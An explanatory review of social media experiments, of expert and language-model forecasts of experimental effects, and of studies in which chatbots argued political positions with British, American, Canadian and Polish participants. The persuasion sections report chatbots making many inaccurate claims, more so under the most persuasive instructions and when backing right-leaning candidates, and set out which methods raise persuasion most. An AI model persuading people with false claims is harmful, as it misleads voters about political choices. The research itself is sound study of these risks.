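Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, found, without altering anyone's feed, that emotional expression spread between friends. Rain changed the emotional content of people's posts, and also of posts by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. The rain can't have affected those friends directly, but the study relies on the words in posts to measure emotion.

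### The dispute over consent

The contagion study caused an outcry. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had properly reviewed the ethics. The study's published paper described agreement to those terms as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the paper's authors had worked, had decided that its review rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

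The journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, responded in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects, and Verma defended the decision to publish. But he expressed concern that the company might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

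The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014) points out that Facebook could have manipulated users' emotions for purely internal reasons without causing this controversy. The company drew criticism because it had tried to answer a scientific question and published the result. A rule that applies only to published research therefore gives companies a reason to keep their experiments secret.

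*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes the "A/B illusion", in which people object to a random comparison of two policies although they would accept either one for everybody. This may explain some of the anger at Facebook's experiment, but not all of it, since many users might also have objected if Facebook had hidden friends' happy posts from everyone. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* records that scholars still disagreed about whether the study was acceptable, and holds that it harmed participants. The published averages suggest little harm to most people, but they can't rule out greater harm to a few.

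### Feeds and political attitudes

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to test whether the algorithms that choose and order posts affect people's politics. In one experiment, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. These users used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Another experiment in the project changed how much people saw from politically like-minded sources and also had no detectable effect on attitudes.

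Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find political effects. The researchers worked independently of the company and recruited consenting participants, so their samples were far smaller than those in the Facebook experiments.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans before the 2024 election. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feed. A language model checked political posts for eight themes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these themes counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

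After three days with no change, the extension moved hostile posts down for some participants and added more for others for a week, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds. Participants then rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Moving hostile posts down raised the average rating by 2.11 degrees (95% range: 0.15 to 4.06), and adding them lowered it by 2.48 degrees (95% range: 0.17 to 4.79).

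Both ranges only just exclude zero, so the true effects could be very small. The effects were also oddly similar in size, given that one change cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the other raised it by only 23%. Still, they went in opposite directions, as expected, and surveys in the feed gave similar results. Those surveys also found about five points less anger, on a scale of 100, when hostile posts moved down and about five points more when they increased. The survey after the experiment detected no emotional effects.

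Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each change in warmth to about three years of the recent rise in partisan hostility in the United States, but a change measured after one week may not last like one that built up over years. They also found no significant effect on how often people shared or liked posts, but the sample was too small to show that a platform could display fewer hostile posts without reducing sharing or liking. The sharing rate was 0.46% with fewer hostile posts and 0.74% in that control group, a difference that chance could explain.

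### Switching X's algorithm on and off

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment measured the effects of both starting and stopping use of the algorithm. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, relative to similar users who kept their old feed.

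| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes from switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of those from switching it off were. Switching it on moved a combined index of political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off barely moved the index, and the estimate was precise enough to exclude a reversal of even half that size. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

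The researchers found a likely reason in people's feeds. The algorithm showed more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and less than half as many posts by news organizations. People who started using it began to follow more conservative activists. Because the chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, those activists' posts would keep appearing even after people switched back to it. Conservative accounts supplied 60% more posts in the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm than in the chronological feeds of people who had not.

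This explanation fits the data but isn't fully proven. Only 599 participants provided their feeds at the end, and people who had chosen the chronological feed might respond differently from others. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the difference between switching on and switching off, but the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways. Opinions also seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents.

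### Why the results differ

The 2020 Meta experiment tested what happens when people stop using an algorithm after years of exposure. It found no political effect, and Gauthier and colleagues found none from the same change. The 2020 result therefore doesn't show that the algorithm had no influence when people began using it. People who leave Facebook altogether also stop seeing the accounts they follow there, which may explain why a 2018 experiment that had people leave reduced polarization.

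Results also depend on the outcome measured. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions about current events, which are probably easier to shift than feelings about a party. Piccardi and colleagues did change those feelings, but they selected posts specifically for their hostility, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes many kinds of content at once. Some of those changes may offset each other.

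The studies also covered different platforms and years. X is an unusually political platform, and its owners can change the algorithm at any time, even during an experiment. So a forecaster can't assume that a change to a feed will have the same average effect on another platform, or even on the same platform a few years later.

### Music Lab

In the voting experiments, spillovers added to an average effect that researchers could estimate. But social influence can also make a result almost impossible to forecast, as the sociologist Matthew Salganik demonstrated with Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts in *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* (2006).

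The Music Lab website let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, and random assignment made the audiences alike on average.

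Different songs won in different worlds. One ranked 26th of 48 among people who chose without seeing the download counts, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. Still, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. When the site listed songs in order of popularity, which made social influence stronger, success was even more unequal and harder to predict.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new listener picks a song with probability equal to its share of downloads so far. If the first listener picks song A, its share rises to two-thirds, and the next listener is twice as likely to pick A as B. After 700 listeners, every possible split of their choices between the two songs is equally likely. The standard deviation of A's share is about 29 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if the listeners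 had chosen independently.

In this model, adding listeners doesn't make each song's share of downloads steadier, as it would if they chose independently, because the luck of the first few choices affects everyone who comes later. An early lead becomes a common cause of later choices, created by the listeners themselves. Each listener picks exactly one song, so the total number of downloads is predictable, but nobody can predict how they will divide between the two songs.

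The same problem limits what researchers can learn from an experiment about which song will win. A single world produces only one winner, even with thousands of listeners, so the researchers needed several worlds to discover that a different song could have won.

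## Forecasting the results of experiments, by experts and by language models

Experiments take time and money, and some questions need several at once. Music Lab, for example, needed eight separate audiences. Forecasting a population's response would be much cheaper. It should also be easier than predicting single lives, because individual luck largely averages out. Even so, experts tend to forecast effects that are far too large, and so did GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. In a test on recent economics papers, models from 2026 overestimated effects much less.

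### The experts' record

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic economists to forecast how hard people would work at a dull task. Participants had ten minutes and scored a point each time they pressed "a" and then "b" on a keyboard. Different groups had different incentives, such as a cent for every 100 points, the same payment two weeks later, or a donation to the Red Cross. The economists saw the results for three groups and forecast the other 15. Their average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Economists with higher rank or more citations were no more accurate.

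Averaging helps because people's errors partly cancel. For any set of forecasts of one number,

mean squared error of the forecasters = squared error of their average + variance of their forecasts

Suppose three people forecast gains of 2, 4 and 9 points, and the true gain is 4. Their squared errors are 4, 0 and 25, with a mean of 9.67. Their average forecast is 5, which has a squared error of 1. The difference, 8.67, is the variance of the forecasts. Averaging removes the error that comes from disagreement, but it can't remove an error that everyone shares, just as a larger population doesn't average out the effect of a common cause.

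The economists shared the error of overestimating how much a two-week delay in payment would lower scores. They expected a fall of 71 points, but scores fell by 25, from 2,029 to 2,004, according to Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*. Bowen compared experts' forecasts in five studies with very crude rules. The rule for the key-pressing task drew straight lines between the three known results and assumed that people cared only about money. It predicted scores about as well as the individual economists did.

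A much larger collection of forecasts gives a more favorable picture. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analyzed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. People overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast predicted fairly well which effects would be larger. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. Consistent exaggeration is easy to correct, for example by halving forecasts that are usually twice the true effect. DellaVigna and Vivalt show how to combine this kind of correction with giving more weight to the more accurate forecasts.

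### The gym megastudy

A megastudy tests many treatments at once in one large group of people, using the same outcome for all of them. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioral science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) reports one with 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists working in small teams designed 54 four-week digital programs to encourage exercise. About 45% of the programs significantly increased weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%. The most effective program offered tiny rewards for returning to the gym after a missed workout. Only 8% of the programs had a measurable effect after the four weeks.

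Impartial judges failed to predict which programs would work best, and experts greatly overestimated the effects. Ninety practitioners from behavioral science companies expected the average program to add 2.5 visits a week, but it added about one visit every six weeks. Bowen found smaller overestimates for two other sets of trials. One set tested 22 text messages encouraging Walmart customers to get a flu vaccine. The other came from government "nudge units", which test small changes in how officials present a choice, such as sending a reminder or simplifying a letter.

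| Outcome | Average forecast | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gym visits per week | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| Flu vaccinations per 100 people | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| People per 100 who took the encouraged action | 5.0 | 1.6 |

For all three averages, a forecast of no effect would have been closer than the experts' forecast, but it would have been a bad guide to policy. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) reports that all 22 text messages raised vaccination rates. A text message that leads to two extra vaccinations per 100 people is well worth sending, but an official who believed that messages do nothing would have sent none.

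Asking more experts to forecast gym visits would hardly have helped, because their shared overestimate of 2.32 visits accounts for 5.4 of their mean squared error of 6.0.

Failing to pick the winner is easier to excuse, because luck partly decides which program comes first. If all 54 programs truly added 0.17 visits, and chance typically moved each estimate by 0.05, the best program would appear to add about 0.28, and nobody could have picked it in advance. Because luck tends to inflate the winner's measured effect in this way, Duckworth and Milkman recommend adjusting it downward.

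### Publication bias

Experts may expect large effects partly because published studies often report them. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges in academic journals with 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest nudge units in the United States. In the journals, the average nudge raised the share of people taking the encouraged action by 8.7 percentage points, a relative increase of about a third. In the nudge units' trials, the average gain was 1.4 points, or 8% in relative terms.

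The main reason is publication bias, which arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published. Suppose a nudge truly adds 2 points, and many small trials test it, each with a standard error of 2.5 points. A trial is statistically significant only if its measured gain is at least 4.9 points, which will happen by luck in about one in eight trials. If journals publish only those trials, the average published gain will be about 6.1 points, three times the true gain. With a standard error of 0.5 points, nearly every trial would be significant, and the average published gain would be close to 2 points.

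DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap between the journals and the nudge units. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges themselves. (Journals and nudge units don't test the same mix, and a default such as automatic pension enrollment can have a much larger effect than a reminder.)

Psychologists also seem to put too much trust in published results. They gave 44 published studies an average 54% chance of replicating, but Bowen estimates from the replications that the true figure was about 32%. A language model that learns from the same literature could easily pick up the same bias.

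### GPT-4 and 70 survey experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4's forecasts in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, published in *Nature*. They assembled 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which leaves less room for selective reporting.

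The forecasts came from synthetic respondents, which are language models prompted to answer as a person of a given description would. Suppose an experiment tests whether a paragraph about costs changes support for a policy, measured from 0 to 100. The prompt contains a description of a person, the text that participants read and the survey question. The researchers run it with and without the paragraph, for many descriptions that together resemble the population. If the simulated answers average 54 with the paragraph and 50 without it, the predicted effect is 4 points.

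GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. GPT-4 might have memorized some published results, so the researchers looked separately at studies that were not public when its training data ended. For those studies, the earlier version reported a correlation of 0.90, so memorization can't explain the success.

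The correlations were lower for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. They may have been lower because treatments in a megastudy all aim at the same outcome, so the differences between them may be small. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested practical uses, such as choosing which treatments to try and finding results that need replication, and examined risks including bias and misuse.

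### A high correlation with the wrong sizes

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, which a correlation doesn't show. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. But the squared errors are 1, 4 and 9, the same as if it had predicted zero every time.

GPT-4's forecasts were close to this example. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalyzed 156 effects that the original researchers had hypothesized. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.81, yet the mean squared error of the predictions was only 10% lower than that of always predicting zero. When they multiplied the predictions by a correction factor estimated from the other studies, the error was 66% lower.

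Those two figures allow a rough estimate of the exaggeration. Let f be a predicted effect, b the measured effect and s the correction factor. Compared with predicting zero, the squared error falls by the proportion

2sA − s²B, where A = Σfb/Σb² and B = Σf²/Σb²

This is 0.10 when s = 1. Its maximum, A²/B, is about 0.66 and occurs when s = A/B. Solving for A and B gives a best factor of about 0.52, so GPT-4's predictions were roughly twice as large as they should have been.

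Shao and colleagues also show that a simulation can seem to match human results without containing much information. They counted a prediction as a match if it was reliably within 0.20 standard deviations of the human effect. GPT-4 matched 58 of the 156 effects, but always predicting zero would have matched 72. GPT-4 matched 16 effects that a prediction of zero did not, whereas random noise around zero would have matched only one or two of these. GPT-4's forecasts therefore contained information, but the number of matches was a poor measure of it.

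### Realistic answers and inaccurate effects

Synthetic respondents can give realistic answers and still get a treatment's effect wrong. Suppose real support for a policy averages 60 without a message and 62 with it. A simulation that gives 61 and 60 is within two points of both averages, but it gets the direction of the effect wrong. A simulation that gives 50 and 52 gets the effect right, even though both of its averages are 10 points too low.

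Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this problem in data on 59,508 people in 62 countries and 11 treatments meant to change climate attitudes and behavior. The three small, older language models they used predicted individual answers almost as well as standard regressions, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the average treatment effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions' estimates.

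Giving the models examples of answers from similar people improved the individual predictions but made most of the effect estimates worse. For environmental action, one model's error rose from 8 points to 44. The models did particularly badly on behavior. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11 among real people but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers, apparently because the model predicted people's actions from their beliefs.

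This is also a reason for caution about models trained further on past experiments, such as those in SocSci210, a collection covering 210 social science studies. Such training can bring simulated answers closer to people's real answers, but that alone is weak evidence that a model can predict the effect of a new treatment.

*The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) describes research showing that language models can understate the variation within demographic groups and sometimes portray a group more as outsiders see it than as its members see themselves. Understating variation may do little harm to an estimate of the average, but it can hide a minority who respond very differently.

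In another study, language models generally failed to reproduce people's choices in a strategic task, where the best choice depends on what others do. Researchers have also built "digital twins", synthetic respondents each based on one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins predicted the same people's other answers better than chance, but reproduced only some of the patterns found in experiments with those people.

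Generating more answers doesn't solve these problems, because all of a model's synthetic respondents share its mistakes.

Newer models can also underestimate effects. Shao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate 4,003 Americans from an experiment in which some people learned that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. Each simulated respondent answered both with and without this message, which no real participant could do. The message changed real participants' beliefs about what others think by 0.35 standard deviations, but simulated respondents' beliefs by only 0.07. The simulation correctly showed almost no change in people's intentions to speak up about the climate, though a forecast of zero would have done the same.

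### Direct forecasts by the models of 2026

A model can also forecast an effect without simulating any participants. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave several models researchers' preregistered study plans and asked for the size of each effect and an uncertainty range. The models had no web access, and Vivalt scored each one only on papers that first appeared after its reported training cutoff. The full set has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The table covers the 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, with effects in standard deviations.

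| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error was about half that of always predicting zero effect. Some of the remaining error came from chance variation in the measured effects. After Vivalt subtracted this variation where standard errors were available, Astra's error was 0.015, compared with 0.038 for predicting zero. The slope relating measured effects to Astra's forecasts was 0.86, where 1 would mean no exaggeration. That is much closer to 1 than GPT-4's factor of about one half, although the experiments and methods differed.

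The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the real result fell inside the model's 80% range between 75% and 83% of the time, and wider ranges generally went with larger errors.

Some results may have leaked into the models' training data. Leaked results should produce unusually accurate forecasts, but the models still beat the average from other papers when Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the models had forecast best. Selection is a bigger concern, because Vivalt could use only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions drawn from the research plans, mostly because the papers reported no matching result. The sample also favors studies with detailed plans, which may be easier to forecast. Vivalt compared the models with simple rules, so the results don't show whether the models would beat experts on the same questions.

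Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which is small compared with the effect of a job training program but large compared with the effects of many nudges and website changes. The average nudge-unit trial raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points from a base of about 17.5%, or 0.037 standard deviations. For an online shop where 5% of visitors buy something, a 1% relative gain in purchases is 0.002 standard deviations. A model could correctly predict that most such changes do very little without helping the shop choose a design.

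### Using forecasts alongside experiments

Chou and colleagues wrote their paper after a 2026 roundtable of academics and experimenters from companies including Netflix, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. They broadly agree that organizations should validate evidence for its intended use. A model that screens ideas only has to separate promising ones from poor ones, but one that supports a launch decision must estimate benefits and harms accurately. They disagree about whether synthetic evidence can replace live experiments. The case for replacing them is strongest when tests on real people are slow, expensive or risky, but a wrong forecast can also have serious consequences in those situations.

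Screening ideas with a model, even an imperfect one, could greatly reduce the number of users a company needs for experiments. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas are good, and the 200 that a model ranks highest include 60 of them. Testing only those 200 would require a fifth as many experiments but miss 40 good ideas. The company would not know about the missed ideas unless it also tested some that the model had rejected, as Chou and colleagues recommend. A random 100 of the 800 rejected ideas would include about five good ones, enough to estimate roughly how many the screening had missed.

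Forecasts can also make a small human sample more informative. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls simulated respondents unreliable as replacements for people and mainly studies other uses of model predictions. One such use, prediction-powered inference, corrects the predictions with real outcomes. Suppose a model predicts that 12% of a company's customers will renew a service. In a random sample of 2,000 customers, it predicts 11.5%, but only 10% renew. The model overestimates renewals in the sample by 1.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all customers is 12 − 1.5 = 10.5%. The method includes the correction's sampling error in the final uncertainty. That error is smaller when the model predicts individual outcomes more accurately.

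The roundtable group agreed most firmly on the value of keeping good records of experiments, but did not agree on how much detail to require. Chou and colleagues want the records to include inconclusive and abandoned ideas, because otherwise a company's archive may preserve mostly successes and memorable failures. A model trained on such an archive would probably overestimate how well new ideas will work, for much the same reason that readers of academic journals overestimate the effects of nudges.

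## Experiments on political persuasion by chatbots

Language models can both forecast and change people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The average conversation moved people about 9 points on a 100-point scale toward the position the model argued for. Giving the model data about the person added only 0.4 points, while several methods applied the same way to everyone added 2 or 3.

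### How the experiments worked

Each participant rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned the model, one of eight persuasion strategies, and whether the model received personal data. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

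The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, so an effect of 9 points doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides.

The most persuasive unmodified model was the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, at 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 reached 10.5 and xAI's Grok-3 reached 9.1. In the conversations whose model, training and instructions should have made them most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

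### Tailored and generic persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring arguments to each person. They added the person's initial rating and reasons to the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that came with personal details such as age, education and political party, and used the same details to choose among possible replies.

They also tested changes that need no such data. One was post-training, which is further training after a model has learned from a huge body of text. Another was a reward model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

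| Change | Added effect (points) | Uses a personal profile? |
|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | No |
| Conversation instead of one written message | 2.9 to 3.6 | No |
| Reward model, open models | 2.3 | No |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | No |
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 | No |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.6 | No |
| Personalization | 0.4 | Yes |

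Personalization probably had a real effect, with a 95% range from 0.2 to 0.6 points, but no version of it added more than one point. Telling the model to use facts added about five times as much as personalization did. The effect of compute is less certain for commercial models, whose developers train them in different ways. Among those models alone, ten times the compute added 0.3 points, with a range from −1.2 to 1.9.

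Model size also mattered less than it might appear from the table. The reward model raised a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the roughly 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations added almost nothing. One possible reason is that many of those conversations had succeeded because the person was easy to persuade.

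Even a "generic" chatbot adapts to people in that it answers what they say. Comparing conversations with written messages gives a rough limit on how much this can matter. Reading a single 200-word message moved people about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them about 10. A fixed text therefore produced about two-thirds of the effect, and the rest may be partly because conversations contained more information.

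Earlier studies disagreed about the value of microtargeting, the tailoring of political messages to individuals. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, reported that ads were more persuasive when they matched people's personalities, and warned that AI could turn such targeting into a "manipulation machine". Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4's tailored and untailored messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

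Those null results don't rule out a small benefit. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for people's earlier opinions, an experiment needs about 19,500 people in each group to reliably detect a gain of 0.43 points. The larger experiments could measure such a gain, which was about a twentieth of the average conversation's effect.

### Information and accuracy

The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. Instructions to tell stories, appeal to people's moral values or draw out their views first were less effective than instructions to give evidence.

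A later experiment tested this explanation by slowing the AI down. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. They moved people 8.3 points, while the AI moved them about 13. Some of the debaters then practiced against the AI and studied its methods, which reduced its lead to 4.1 points. When the researchers made the AI write messages of about 55 words and take a minute and a half over each, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and its lead disappeared.

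Slowing the AI changed more than the number of claims it made, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of those claims. But the slower AI could still respond to each person, so a special talent for reading people is an unlikely explanation for the results. Among the human persuaders, those who relied mainly on stories, values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

In the 2025 experiments, an automated check rated 81% of 466,769 claims by the AI as accurate, and on a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the most persuasive methods tended to lower accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive conversations contained 22 claims on average, of which about six or seven (30%) were inaccurate, while the average conversation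 contained fewer than six, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Telling one model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

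People were poor at spotting the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, so a chatbot can be persuasive without being unreliable.

### Conversations before three elections

Opinions about presidential candidates were harder to change than opinions about policies, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) described an experiment before the 2024 election in which they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before the national elections of 2025. Participants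 rated their preference between the two main candidates from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation.

The table shows the gap in final preference between people who talked to opposing chatbots. These figures are not directly comparable with the British ones, which measure one side's effect against a control group. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each accounted for half the gap.

| Election | Usual chatbot | Without facts | Without personalization |
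|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.9 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 | 4.2 | Not tested |
| Poland, 2025 | 9.9 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

In the Polish election experiment, removing facts reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 7.7 points. Removing personalization reduced it by 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. The 95% range runs from a 6-point reduction to a 3-point increase, so this result alone can't rule out a substantial benefit from personalization. It is consistent with the much more precise British estimate.

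Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without a strong view, chatbots arguing opposite sides produced a gap of 22.7 points. People probably had firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics and had already heard most of the arguments about him.

Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that in all three countries, chatbots supporting the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those supporting the other candidate. The models had instructions to stay factual.

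### Comparison with political advertising

Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, so the best comparison is with how people said they would vote. In the American experiment, the share intending to vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot than after talking to the pro-Trump one. The gap for Trump was 2.2 points. Half of each gap, about 1.5 and 1.1 points, is somewhat more than the effect of an ad. The gaps were larger in Canada, at 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre.

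According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, four times the effect of video ads in the 2016 and 2020 elections. That figure covers only likely Trump voters, who had the most room to move toward Harris, and it measures a preference rating, not a vote. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters less, by 1.5 points according to 404 Media and by 2.3 points in conversations about policy, according to figures a co-author gave Science in Poland.

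The conversations also took much more of people's attention. The American ones lasted about eight minutes, so an advantage over a short video ad is not surprising.

Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot said they were more likely to vote, by 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, and Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot did so by 2.6 points, but nobody checked whether Lin's participants voted. Facebook's voting message had a smaller effect, 0.39 percentage points, but that effect was on turnout measured from official records.

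### How much of the effect lasts

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the British experiments of 2025, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

Lin and colleagues reported that about a third of the American effect remained after more than a month, but this estimate is weaker. They compared each person's change at the follow-up with their change right after the conversation. People whose opinions moved a lot may differ in other ways from those whose opinions barely moved, and random assignment doesn't remove those differences. Lin and colleagues think such differences are unlikely to explain the result, because the first two ratings were only minutes apart. Comparing the randomly assigned groups directly gave a similar figure, 26% of the original effect, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

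The longest follow-up found much smaller lasting effects. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from the experiments with debaters and other human persuaders, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% range from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a result consistent with no effect.

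The small effect remaining after ten months is evidence against the possibility that people changed their ratings right after the conversation to please the researchers, since they would have had little reason to do so again that much later. The follow-ups measured the effects of earlier conversations, so they don't show whether regular conversations would sustain the effect.

### From opinions to actions

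Changing a rating takes no effort, so it is only a proxy for what campaigns want people to do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign, they had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization.

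The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also increased donations, by £0.08 per person in the first experiment.

The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Instructing the chatbot to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies produced the largest gain in signatures, 23.7 points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

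Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was 0.05. With so few versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the two may still be moderately related. Even so, an experiment that measures only opinions is a poor basis for choosing a method to get signatures.

AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, and those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity gave 7 pence more. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no difference in donations between the AI and canvasser groups.

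Signing a petition and giving away part of a bonus are real actions but easy ones. A chatbot's effect on these actions doesn't establish a similar effect on voting, a choice people have usually thought about for longer.

### Who takes part and what else they hear

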